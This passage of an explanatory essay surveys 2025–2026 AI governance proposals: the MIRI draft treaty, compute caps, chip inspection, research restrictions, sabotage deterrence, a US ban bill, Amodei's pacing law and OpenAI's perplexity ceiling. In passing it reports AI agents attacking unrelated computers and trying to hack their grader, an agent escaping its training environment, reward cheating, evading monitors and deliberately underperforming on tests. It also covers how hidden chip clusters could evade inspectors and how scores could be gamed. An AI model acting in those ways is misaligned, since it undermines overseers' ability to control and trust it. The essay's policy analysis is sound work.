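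The test works best if developers can keep the three properties separate, which Aguirre concedes is difficult because pushing one of them far tends to raise the others. His definition of autonomy sensibly includes systems that somebody could easily turn into agents, because developers did that with chatbots. But this means the test now covers many more systems than it did in early 2025. The leading agents of late 2026 work for long periods on almost all kinds of office tasks and match experts at many, so they seem to belong in tier 3. Their developers would have to guarantee a limit on the risk of major harm, which nobody can yet do for such general systems. Regulators would then have to withdraw products that many people use or accept something weaker than a guarantee.

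### A coalition led by two countries

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a more detailed plan in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty with a commentary on each of its 15 articles. Members would promise not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test an AI for that ability, so members would treat any unauthorised training above the agreed limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

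The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council. They could admit other countries to the council, but every country on it would have to consent to its decisions. Countries outside the council could only recommend changes. A technical body would track chips, test AI systems and propose new limits. In an emergency, its director could change a limit at once, for up to 30 days.

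An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, had a 15-country council that included the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and took most decisions by majority. The MIRI team switched to a council of two because the United States and China lead in AI and a small council can act quickly.

But the smaller council makes cheating harder to investigate. In both versions, members can ask for a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. In the 15-country version, a majority could order one, but in the two-country version both must agree. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own laboratory, much as a permanent member of the Security Council can block an inquiry under the Biological Weapons Convention. The other country would have to rely on its own intelligence services. The draft helps those services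 by forbidding deliberate concealment and by giving both governments everything the technical body learns.

### Limits on training and chips

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
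| More than 10^23 operations of further training for a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

Some existing models had already been trained with more computing than the main limit allows. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24. People could keep using these models, which Miotti's treaty would not allow, but could not train them much further. Members would keep the general AI they had when they signed and could go on developing specialised systems.

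Within 120 days, members would have to register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and keep it in a facility open to inspection. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

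Owners could keep running existing AI on registered chips. Inspectors could check for prohibited training by measuring power use, installing tamper-proof cameras or repeating some of the work themselves. They could also slow the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If inspectors could not tell what a facility was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

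The drafters think that intelligence services could probably find a secret cluster of 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. On their assumptions about the speed of an H100, hidden clusters would need the following times:

| Number of chips | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years |
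| 100 | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months |

A country could therefore break the main limit in under two weeks with a cluster that inspectors might never find. With the algorithms of 2025, the trained model would be no better than those people already had. Training a model with 10^26 operations would take a cluster large enough that intelligence services would have a good chance of finding it.

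### Countries that stay out or leave

Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips, or the machines that make them, from members. They could still rent computing from members, whose chips would be under inspection. The export ban would give outsiders a reason to join, as the trade rules of the Montreal Protocol did. Taiwan makes most of the best chips, but its disputed status might prevent it from signing. The drafters suggest it could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

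If any country tried to build a superintelligence, treaty members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. A member that attacked would have to publish its reasons and stop when the threat ended, and could not annex territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate, but a country that never joined would not have made that promise and might have nuclear weapons.

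A member could leave after giving 12 months' notice. It would first have to destroy its large chip clusters and chip-making machines or hand them over, and other members could still attack it if it later tried to build a superintelligence. The drafters admit this would be hard to enforce. Sanctions did not stop North Korea from building bombs after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Ending the ban, and what it would cost

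The agreement would have no end date. In their commentary, the drafters suggest lifting the ban once alignment researchers have been solving problems for years and agree on which methods work. The world would also first need strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The drafters think meeting these conditions might take decades.

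Most of these conditions are matters of judgement, and the United States and China would both have to agree to lift the ban. Either could prolong it indefinitely, as Bostrom feared. The same rule would stop an impatient government from relaxing the limits on its own, though it could still leave the treaty.

The drafters concede that the world would lose some benefits of AI and the United States would lose its lead. Inspectors might leak secrets, and industry and investors would lose money. Governments could also abuse the power to track chips and researchers. But the drafters think the present course is more likely to end in tyranny, because as few as one to ten people might control the first superintelligence.

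MIRI's *Summary* acknowledges that governments were not ready to sign a treaty and describes a more gradual route. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for attacks such as hacking each other's power grids. They would then set up direct lines between officials and warn each other before large training runs. Next, they would negotiate limits on training while testing inspection methods together, and turn the results into an international agreement.

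### How a fixed cap erodes

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. The MIRI drafters relied on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the number needed falls threefold each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published by Ho and other researchers in December 2025, put the yearly reduction at about sixfold. After three years at that rate, the reduction would be 216-fold (6 × 6 × 6), so a developer who stayed just below 10^24 operations could train a model that would have taken about 2 × 10^26 when the agreement began.

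| Years since the cap began | Value of the same computing at a threefold yearly gain | At a sixfold gain | Cap that would hold capability steady at a sixfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 | 36 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 27 | 216 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| 5 | 243 | 7,776 | 1.3 × 10^20 |

Members could lower the cap each year, as Miotti expected, but within three years it would have fallen below 10^22 operations, the point at which monitoring starts. Sixteen unregistered H100s can perform that many in about a week. After about two years and seven months at the sixfold rate, or a little over four years at the threefold rate, that week of training would be worth as much as 10^24 operations had been at the start. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which the drafters consider wrong even if it is possible. Aguirre also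 acknowledges that a cap would not be useful for very long if the computing needed fell by a factor of 2.5 each year.

The erosion may be slower for small clusters. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites evidence that the benefit of some of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. A sixfold gain measured on large models may therefore not carry over fully to a week's training on 16 chips.

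### Restricting research

The MIRI team calls restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but thinks this one is necessary because a cap cannot last while algorithms steadily improve. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold by itself, and another such leap might also come without warning. Researchers might even find an alternative to deep learning that needs very few chips.

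Members would monitor or prohibit research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on spreading training across many small sites, and on better AI chips. They could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on particular uses of AI, such as drug discovery, could continue.

Scher, who also worked on the draft agreement, guesses that criminal penalties and lost investment would cut effort on such research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If a cut to 10 per cent made progress ten times slower, the 216-fold gain would take 30 years instead of three. But the rate of progress might fall by much less than the effort, because people tend to drop their least promising ideas first and a small group can make a large discovery.

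The difficulty is checking compliance. Developers apparently came up with about half of the new algorithms in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, and the agreement would let anyone keep 16 without registering them. Scher knows of no way to find all such clusters reliably. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would still need more chips to find out which were useful.

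Scher lists 28 possible ways to enforce the restrictions, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, sting operations and software that monitors researchers' computers. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people are likely to have the necessary skills, so enforcement is more practical than it may sound. Inspectors could also check that training on registered chips used only known methods. This would catch people who developed a new method in secret and then tried to use it in a large data centre that inspectors could see.

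It would not catch a government that did everything in a secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem. AI makes that problem worse because a project that uses AIs as researchers employs fewer people who might expose it. Scher expects AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. The MIRI team wrote its draft when it was not obvious that existing models could contribute much to building better ones. Once models can do so, inspectors have to know what people are using AI for as well as what they are training.

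Freedom of inquiry would suffer even if everybody complied. Researchers in neighbouring fields might need permission both to begin a project and to publish the results. Officials would decide what was too close to superintelligence, and could extend the restrictions to other approaches to AI, including some inspired by the brain. The drafters' precedent is a 1946 American law that makes information about nuclear weapons design secret from the moment anyone produces it. American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional when a private person produces the information. Machine learning is useful in far more fields than bomb design, so similar rules for AI would affect many more people. Scher also warns that governments could use these powers to repress opponents or suppress legitimate research.

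The restrictions might delay the research that is supposed to end the ban. Training an AI to follow instructions makes it easier to control but also more useful. If officials prohibited a new method of doing this, alignment researchers could not test it, but if they allowed it, companies could use it to make their products more capable. The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations but leaves decisions about research methods to the technical body.

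### The time left to respond to cheating

Chips accumulate during a pause even if algorithms stop improving. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how this could undermine an agreement. In the model, two countries pause their AI development when one is six months behind the other. If the follower cheats from the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up. This is longer than the original six-month gap because at first about 80 per cent of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

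Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their computing every six months. A follower that waits two years before cheating can catch up in less than six months. This gives the leader less time to notice and restart its own programme, so deterring the follower requires more monitoring. After about 19 months in Gan's example, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to about 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

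These dates depend on assumed values for what each government gains from the agreement, so they are not forecasts. But a growing stock of chips would shorten the warning time in any similar agreement. The MIRI draft would let the council limit the production of AI chips, which would slow that growth but also leave fewer chips for running the weaker AI that members wanted to keep.

### Deterrence by sabotage

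*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a way to restrain AI development without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a great power would try to sabotage a rival's project to build an AI that could dominate it, perhaps by secretly corrupting a training run, and might eventually attack the data centre. A government that expects this has less reason to race. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the great powers are already in roughly this position.

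Governments could rely on sabotage without spending years on negotiations or opening their laboratories to foreign inspectors. But without an agreed limit, they would have to guess which projects their rivals would tolerate. Spies would also make mistakes. Suppose one large AI project in ten is an attempt to build superintelligence, and spies recognise 90 per cent of these attempts but raise the alarm over 10 per cent of the harmless projects. Half of their alarms would be false. A government wrongly accused under a treaty could invite inspectors in, but one that faced only the threat of sabotage would have no agreed way to prove its innocence.

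Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, and an attack is usually obvious. Sabotage to prevent superintelligence has to happen before anyone has built it. A government may act too late if it waits for better evidence, or start a war over a project that would have failed anyway if it acts early.

The threat also deters only projects that alarm a country able to attack them. It would not deter the United States and China from building a superintelligence together, and most other countries could do little to stop them. The MIRI agreement includes the same threat as a last resort but adds common limits and inspections, which should make governments less likely to attack by mistake.

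Saboteurs, like inspectors, need to find their target. Large data centres are easy to find and damage, but a few hundred chips in an ordinary building are not. Better algorithms would therefore weaken both deterrence and treaties by reducing the number of chips needed. Gan credits Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum with pointing out in 2025 that technological advances can make deterrence temporary.

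## 2026: Bans, slowdowns and ceilings on capability

By 2026 the treaties were still drafts, and debate had shifted to what legislatures and AI companies might do without one. Three policies are now in dispute. A ban forbids anyone to build AI above some level of ability. A slowdown lets companies keep improving their AI but limits how fast. A ceiling stops them at a fixed level until they can show they are ready to go higher. The best-known proposals for a slowdown and a ceiling come from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who intend to keep building more capable AI.

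### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that Congress has not passed, would ban any person or company from developing or deploying a superintelligence. It would create a cabinet-level agency, advised by a board of experts, to monitor the most advanced AI systems from training onwards. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. All advanced AI development would pause until the agency was running and had set up rules and a process for reviewing models.

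A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. A person could go to prison for up to 20 years, a sentence Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Under the bill, an AI system counts as a superintelligence if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the American government.

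The first test is much easier to pass than Bostrom's definition, under which a superintelligence has to be far better than the best humans in practically every field. Here it only has to match humans, and the bill's sponsors don't specify which humans or how many tasks. Whether the ban covers models already on sale depends on how a court fills those gaps:

| What "match human performance" might mean | Would it cover the leading models of late 2026? |
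|---|---|
| As good as an ordinary adult at many kinds of written work | Almost certainly |
| As good as a trained professional at many kinds of work | Arguably, since they match experts at many tasks but are less reliable at others |
| As good as the best humans in practically every field | No, but this is hard to square with the bill's wording |

A prosecutor could quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in November that AI "is surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain". A defence lawyer could answer with the office tests of early 2026, in which models sometimes made unauthorised changes. The words "easily be modified" also extend the ban to chatbots that somebody could easily turn into agents.

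On the more natural readings, the bill would take today's general models off the market. Some supporters may want that, but the bill would then ban roughly human-level AI, and people could no longer use general models as a substitute for superintelligence. They would still have specialised systems such as AlphaFold.

The second test is closer to what people usually fear. It resembles the definition in the MIRI draft treaty, but Sanders and Casar's summary does not include the limit on computing that accompanies the definition in that draft. The agency could presumably write one into its rules, but until it did, developers would have to guess what was allowed.

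The pause has no end date either. It lasts until the agency has working rules, so a later Congress could prolong it without voting to extend it, by refusing to fund the agency. The bill would bind nobody outside the United States. It would only commit the US government to seek international agreements and use export controls, so a Chinese company could carry on as before unless its government joined in.

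Polls suggest that a ban would be popular, although support depends a lot on the question. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute paid for in autumn 2025, 64 per cent said either that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or that it should never be developed. This figure combines people who want a delay with people who want a permanent ban. In a January 2025 YouGov survey of about 2,300 British adults, paid for by a group that campaigns for such a ban, 60 per cent favoured outlawing the development of AI "smarter" than humans. Neither poll shows how many people would still support a ban if it meant giving up the AI they already use.

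### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have learned little from them about controlling dangerous AI. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By September, when he published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he had changed his mind about the pace for two reasons.

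The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI. Amodei says progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly for this reason. The second was the hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack into the program grading them. The damage was small. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved no better might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

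His September plan has three steps. First, every leading AI company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

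Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. In the simple timing model, this amounts to claiming that the transition risk is now falling fast enough to make waiting worthwhile. The evidence for this is indirect. Researchers have better models to study than they had in 2023, but having more examples of misbehaviour does not guarantee that they will learn how to prevent it.

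He went further in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five principles:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies have to assess the dangers of their models.
- **Testing and auditing.** Companies have to test the models and submit to audits.
- **Embedded evaluators.** The outside evaluators from his September plan become compulsory.
- **A speed limit.** Companies may not let AI improve itself without restraint.
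- **Pacing the frontier.** The most advanced AI develops slowly enough for safety work to keep up.

The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before a new model could help improve its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, along with a delay in training.

The effect of a wait depends on how fast AI would otherwise be improving. Suppose each model helps to build the next one, and the company does no other work on the next one during the wait. The number of new models in a year would then be 365 divided by the sum of the building time and the wait:

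| Days to build the next model | Models a year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 90 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

A 14-day wait hardly affects a company that takes six months to build each model. But once AI can build its successor in a week, a 90-day wait limits the company to about four generations a year, however capable the models become. That makes the wait well suited to preventing an intelligence explosion. It would be less effective than it appears in the table if older models kept working on the successor during the wait, or if the company made each new model a bigger improvement on the last.

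The wait guarantees time for evaluation, but it does not guarantee safety. Evaluators who cannot recognise a badly misaligned model in 14 days may not recognise it in 90, and somebody still has to decide what happens if they find one.

### Whether slowing down is easier than stopping

Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are very large, and that he believes companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

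The first reason, that rivals could overtake a country that stops, also counts against slowing down. Amodei answers that the United States has a large enough lead to allow some caution and can protect that lead by restricting chip exports. This supports a short slowdown better than a long one. But an agreement to slow down may be harder to enforce than an agreement to stop, because inspectors would have to work out whether a large training run was going too fast, whereas during a pause any such run would be a violation.

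The other two reasons depend on how dangerous AI is. Someone who thinks careful companies can make the risk very small has little reason to give up the benefits. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog about AI, complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of present systems' problems, apart from the economic and social ones, but he does not think the same methods will be enough for superintelligence.

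He also questions Amodei's "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good safety practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz agrees that this happens, but Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, and its rivals copy that too. If even the best company's precautions are "woefully inadequate", as he believes, encouraging both races does more harm than good. Amodei concedes that a company does not have to be in the lead for others to copy its practices, which weakens the case for staying there.

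Mowshowitz and Amodei agree on much of what the law should do. Both want any federal act to set a minimum that states can exceed, and both want AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have obeyed the regulations. Mowshowitz also supports the three bills on chips and exports that Amodei backs.

### OpenAI's ceiling

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, said people should limit how far superintelligence exceeds them. In the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also write that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

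The limits would rise as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman think the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. They do not say where it should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

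In his commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is fair so far, because a limit with no number and no one to enforce it cannot stop anyone. It might be unfair to a later version, since a ceiling that companies could not raise until they had solved a hard problem would work like a ban while the problem remained unsolved.

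### What perplexity measures

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by *perplexity*, which they call the closest approximation to a model's IQ. The idea comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026). He argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from learning to predict a very large collection of data. Perplexity measures how well a model has learned to do that.

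A language model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it gives a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose it gave the three tokens that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of this number, so the model's perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model might give each of the three tokens a probability of 1/2, for a perplexity of 2.

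For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formula is

perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or *loss*, where lower is better. The first model's loss is about 1.39 and the second's is about 0.69.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of Pachocki's figures. If they are natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to these perplexities:

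| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 |
| About 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | A model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further "transformative capabilities" that he expects but cannot name |

Small differences in the score therefore go with large differences in ability. Scores have also begun to improve faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the scores of 13 OpenAI models for METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, so a first limit in that range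 would soon matter.

Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross such a limit until they reach a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. He expects that as models improve, those monitors will become less reliable and models will get better at noticing when people are testing them.

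He also lists four difficulties with his idea, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, repeat:

- It is hard to compare scores from different laboratories.
- A score does not reveal which dangerous things a model can do.
- The measure misses improvements made after the first stage of training.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the loss cannot fall to zero, and developers cannot tell how much improvement is left.

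The second difficulty would make it hard to set the limit correctly. A limit at 0.70 would be a guess about where the danger begins because, as Yudkowsky commented, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be. But he found three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

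Companies train models in two main stages. In *pretraining* the model learns to predict text, and in *reinforcement learning* it practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for doing them well. Perplexity measures only the result of the first stage. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), reports the scores that Kaplan used to show what this leaves out:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | General capability score |
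|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A falling limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from the later stages of training, so a limit just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of it.

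Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its model's score worse without making the model weaker. If developers halved the probability a model gives each correct token and moved the other half to nonsense, its perplexity would double, adding 0.69 to its loss. A model at 0.76 would then score 1.45 and look much worse than GPT-3.5, although a few lines of code could restore its original predictions. Larsen and colleagues give the simpler example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on any text containing one but could still be extremely capable.

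Auditors would notice these crude tricks, but they would have more trouble with a company that changed its training for a possibly legitimate reason, such as teaching the model to predict several tokens at once. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and try to reveal hidden abilities by training the model further.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. A model rewarded for high scores may learn to cheat. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this kind of training, and Kaplan cites evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A ceiling could therefore produce models that are slightly less capable but more likely to misbehave. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also cites Kaplan's post for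 the point that companies could use the time to develop better training methods for when the limit rises.

Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: a model's overall ability once its training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers than loss is, but they are harder to measure, and a model that can tell it is being tested might do badly on purpose. As an Anthropic executive, Kaplan also has a commercial interest in which limit the industry adopts, as OpenAI's executives do, though that is no reason to doubt the scores.

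### How much a ceiling would slow progress

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how fast AI would have progressed if companies had been unable to lower their models' perplexity. Ivanov measured how general ability depended on perplexity and release date in 19 models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, ability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models. Progress would therefore have continued at about 52 per cent of its normal speed, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent.

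Ivanov concludes that a ceiling could at most halve the speed of progress, but warns that this result may not carry over to the leading companies. A company forbidden to improve its pretraining would put more money and talent into everything else. That could bring rapid progress, judging by Kaplan's figures. The score rose by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, which OpenAI released 11 months apart, with roughly the same loss. That is 24 points a year, faster than Ivanov's open models improved without a ceiling, if the two scales are comparable.

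A ceiling on perplexity has an advantage over the compute caps in the draft treaties, which become less effective as algorithms improve. Perplexity measures the result of pretraining, whatever resources went into it, so better pretraining algorithms do not weaken the limit. But these algorithms would accumulate unused, and Larsen and colleagues worry that somebody might steal them, or that a company that abandoned the limit could use them to catch up very quickly. They would also like to restrict research on pretraining algorithms.

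They still favour the ceiling, as long as a reasonable third party decides whether companies are obeying it. It would gain some time, and people could improve the rules once they existed. But they think present models may already be good enough for further reinforcement learning to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build something even more intelligent without lowering perplexity. A commenter on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) would rather limit computing or make companies wait before using new models, and doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

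### Why one company's limit may not suit another

Even companies that honestly wanted to adopt the same ceiling would first have to agree on units for measuring loss. Suppose two equally good models predict the same passage with the same total loss, 91 on the logarithmic scale. One company's software divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other's into 130. The first model's loss per token is 91 ÷ 100, or 0.91, and the second's is 91 ÷ 130, or 0.70. The first appears to be at GPT-4's level, while the second appears to have reached the point where Pachocki expects transformative abilities.

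Davidmanheim points out that the difference is real, because Anthropic's software uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. An unadjusted limit would stop Anthropic first. OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment is easy, and they are right about this part. If the passage has 400 characters, dividing by that number gives both models the same score of about 0.23.

The choice of text is harder to settle. OpenAI tested its models on code from its own codebase, which it is unlikely to hand to competitors. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that each laboratory uses its own data and units, so people can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that OpenAI's recent acceleration may partly reflect a greater emphasis on code in training. Ivanov found that switching between code and other text made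 little difference for open models. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily make a shared test.

Even with a shared test, the same score would not be equally dangerous at every company. OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can monitor the models, which varies with a company's post-training and the quality of its monitors. One company might safely run a model at 0.70 while another could no longer monitor its model at 0.76. A limit strict enough for the careless company would seem pointless to the careful one, which would have a reason to leave the agreement.

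### Who has to obey

None of this yet binds an AI company that changes its mind:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's ban | A bill | A new federal agency |
| Amodei's five principles | An outline for a law | Governments, if they adopt it |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic's own policy | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's ceiling | A proposal without a number | Nobody named |
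| White House accord of 29 September | A voluntary agreement | The companies themselves |

Under the White House accord, AI companies agreed to establish safety standards and best practices. Amodei says it also encourages the whole industry to accept embedded evaluators. Altman thinks talks about perplexity could help carry it out. The accord gives the companies a place to negotiate, but a company can still decide that a standard is too expensive.

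In September, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from its isolated training environment. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". This is some evidence that a leading developer can pause despite competition. But OpenAI stopped because of a fault in its own system, its competitors did not have to stop with it, and it then resumed. Altman and Brockman reasonably conclude that cautious companies need shared rules to avoid falling behind.

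Governments have mostly preferred voluntary cooperation to binding rules. The White House has chosen a voluntary accord and set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Britain's institute for testing advanced models depends largely on developers' cooperation. China proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI in 2025. It already requires companies to register public chatbots and assess their security, but these rules mainly govern what chatbots may say and put no ceiling on capability.

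The hotline might help to contain an accident, and neither country would have to give up any progress for it. A common ceiling would be a much larger concession. Amodei wants to ask China to accept one while continuing to deny it the best chips, and a Chinese official might reasonably see that as a request to stay behind.

### Sceptics

Some people oppose a ban because they doubt that superintelligence is a useful target for legislation. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change society over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools. They also distinguish intelligence from power, and think people can keep control of very capable systems by limiting what those systems are allowed to do. They fear that restricting who may build AI would concentrate it in a few hands, and would rather make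 society more resilient.

The complaint about definitions is strong, as the first test in Sanders and Casar's bill shows. But it supports writing a better definition more than it supports rejecting all bans, since legislators can forbid specific things that developers can measure in advance, as the treaty drafters tried to do with computing. The argument from slow adoption works well for hospitals and law firms but is much weaker for AI research, where the companies that build new models are also the first to use them and do not have to wait for others to adopt them.
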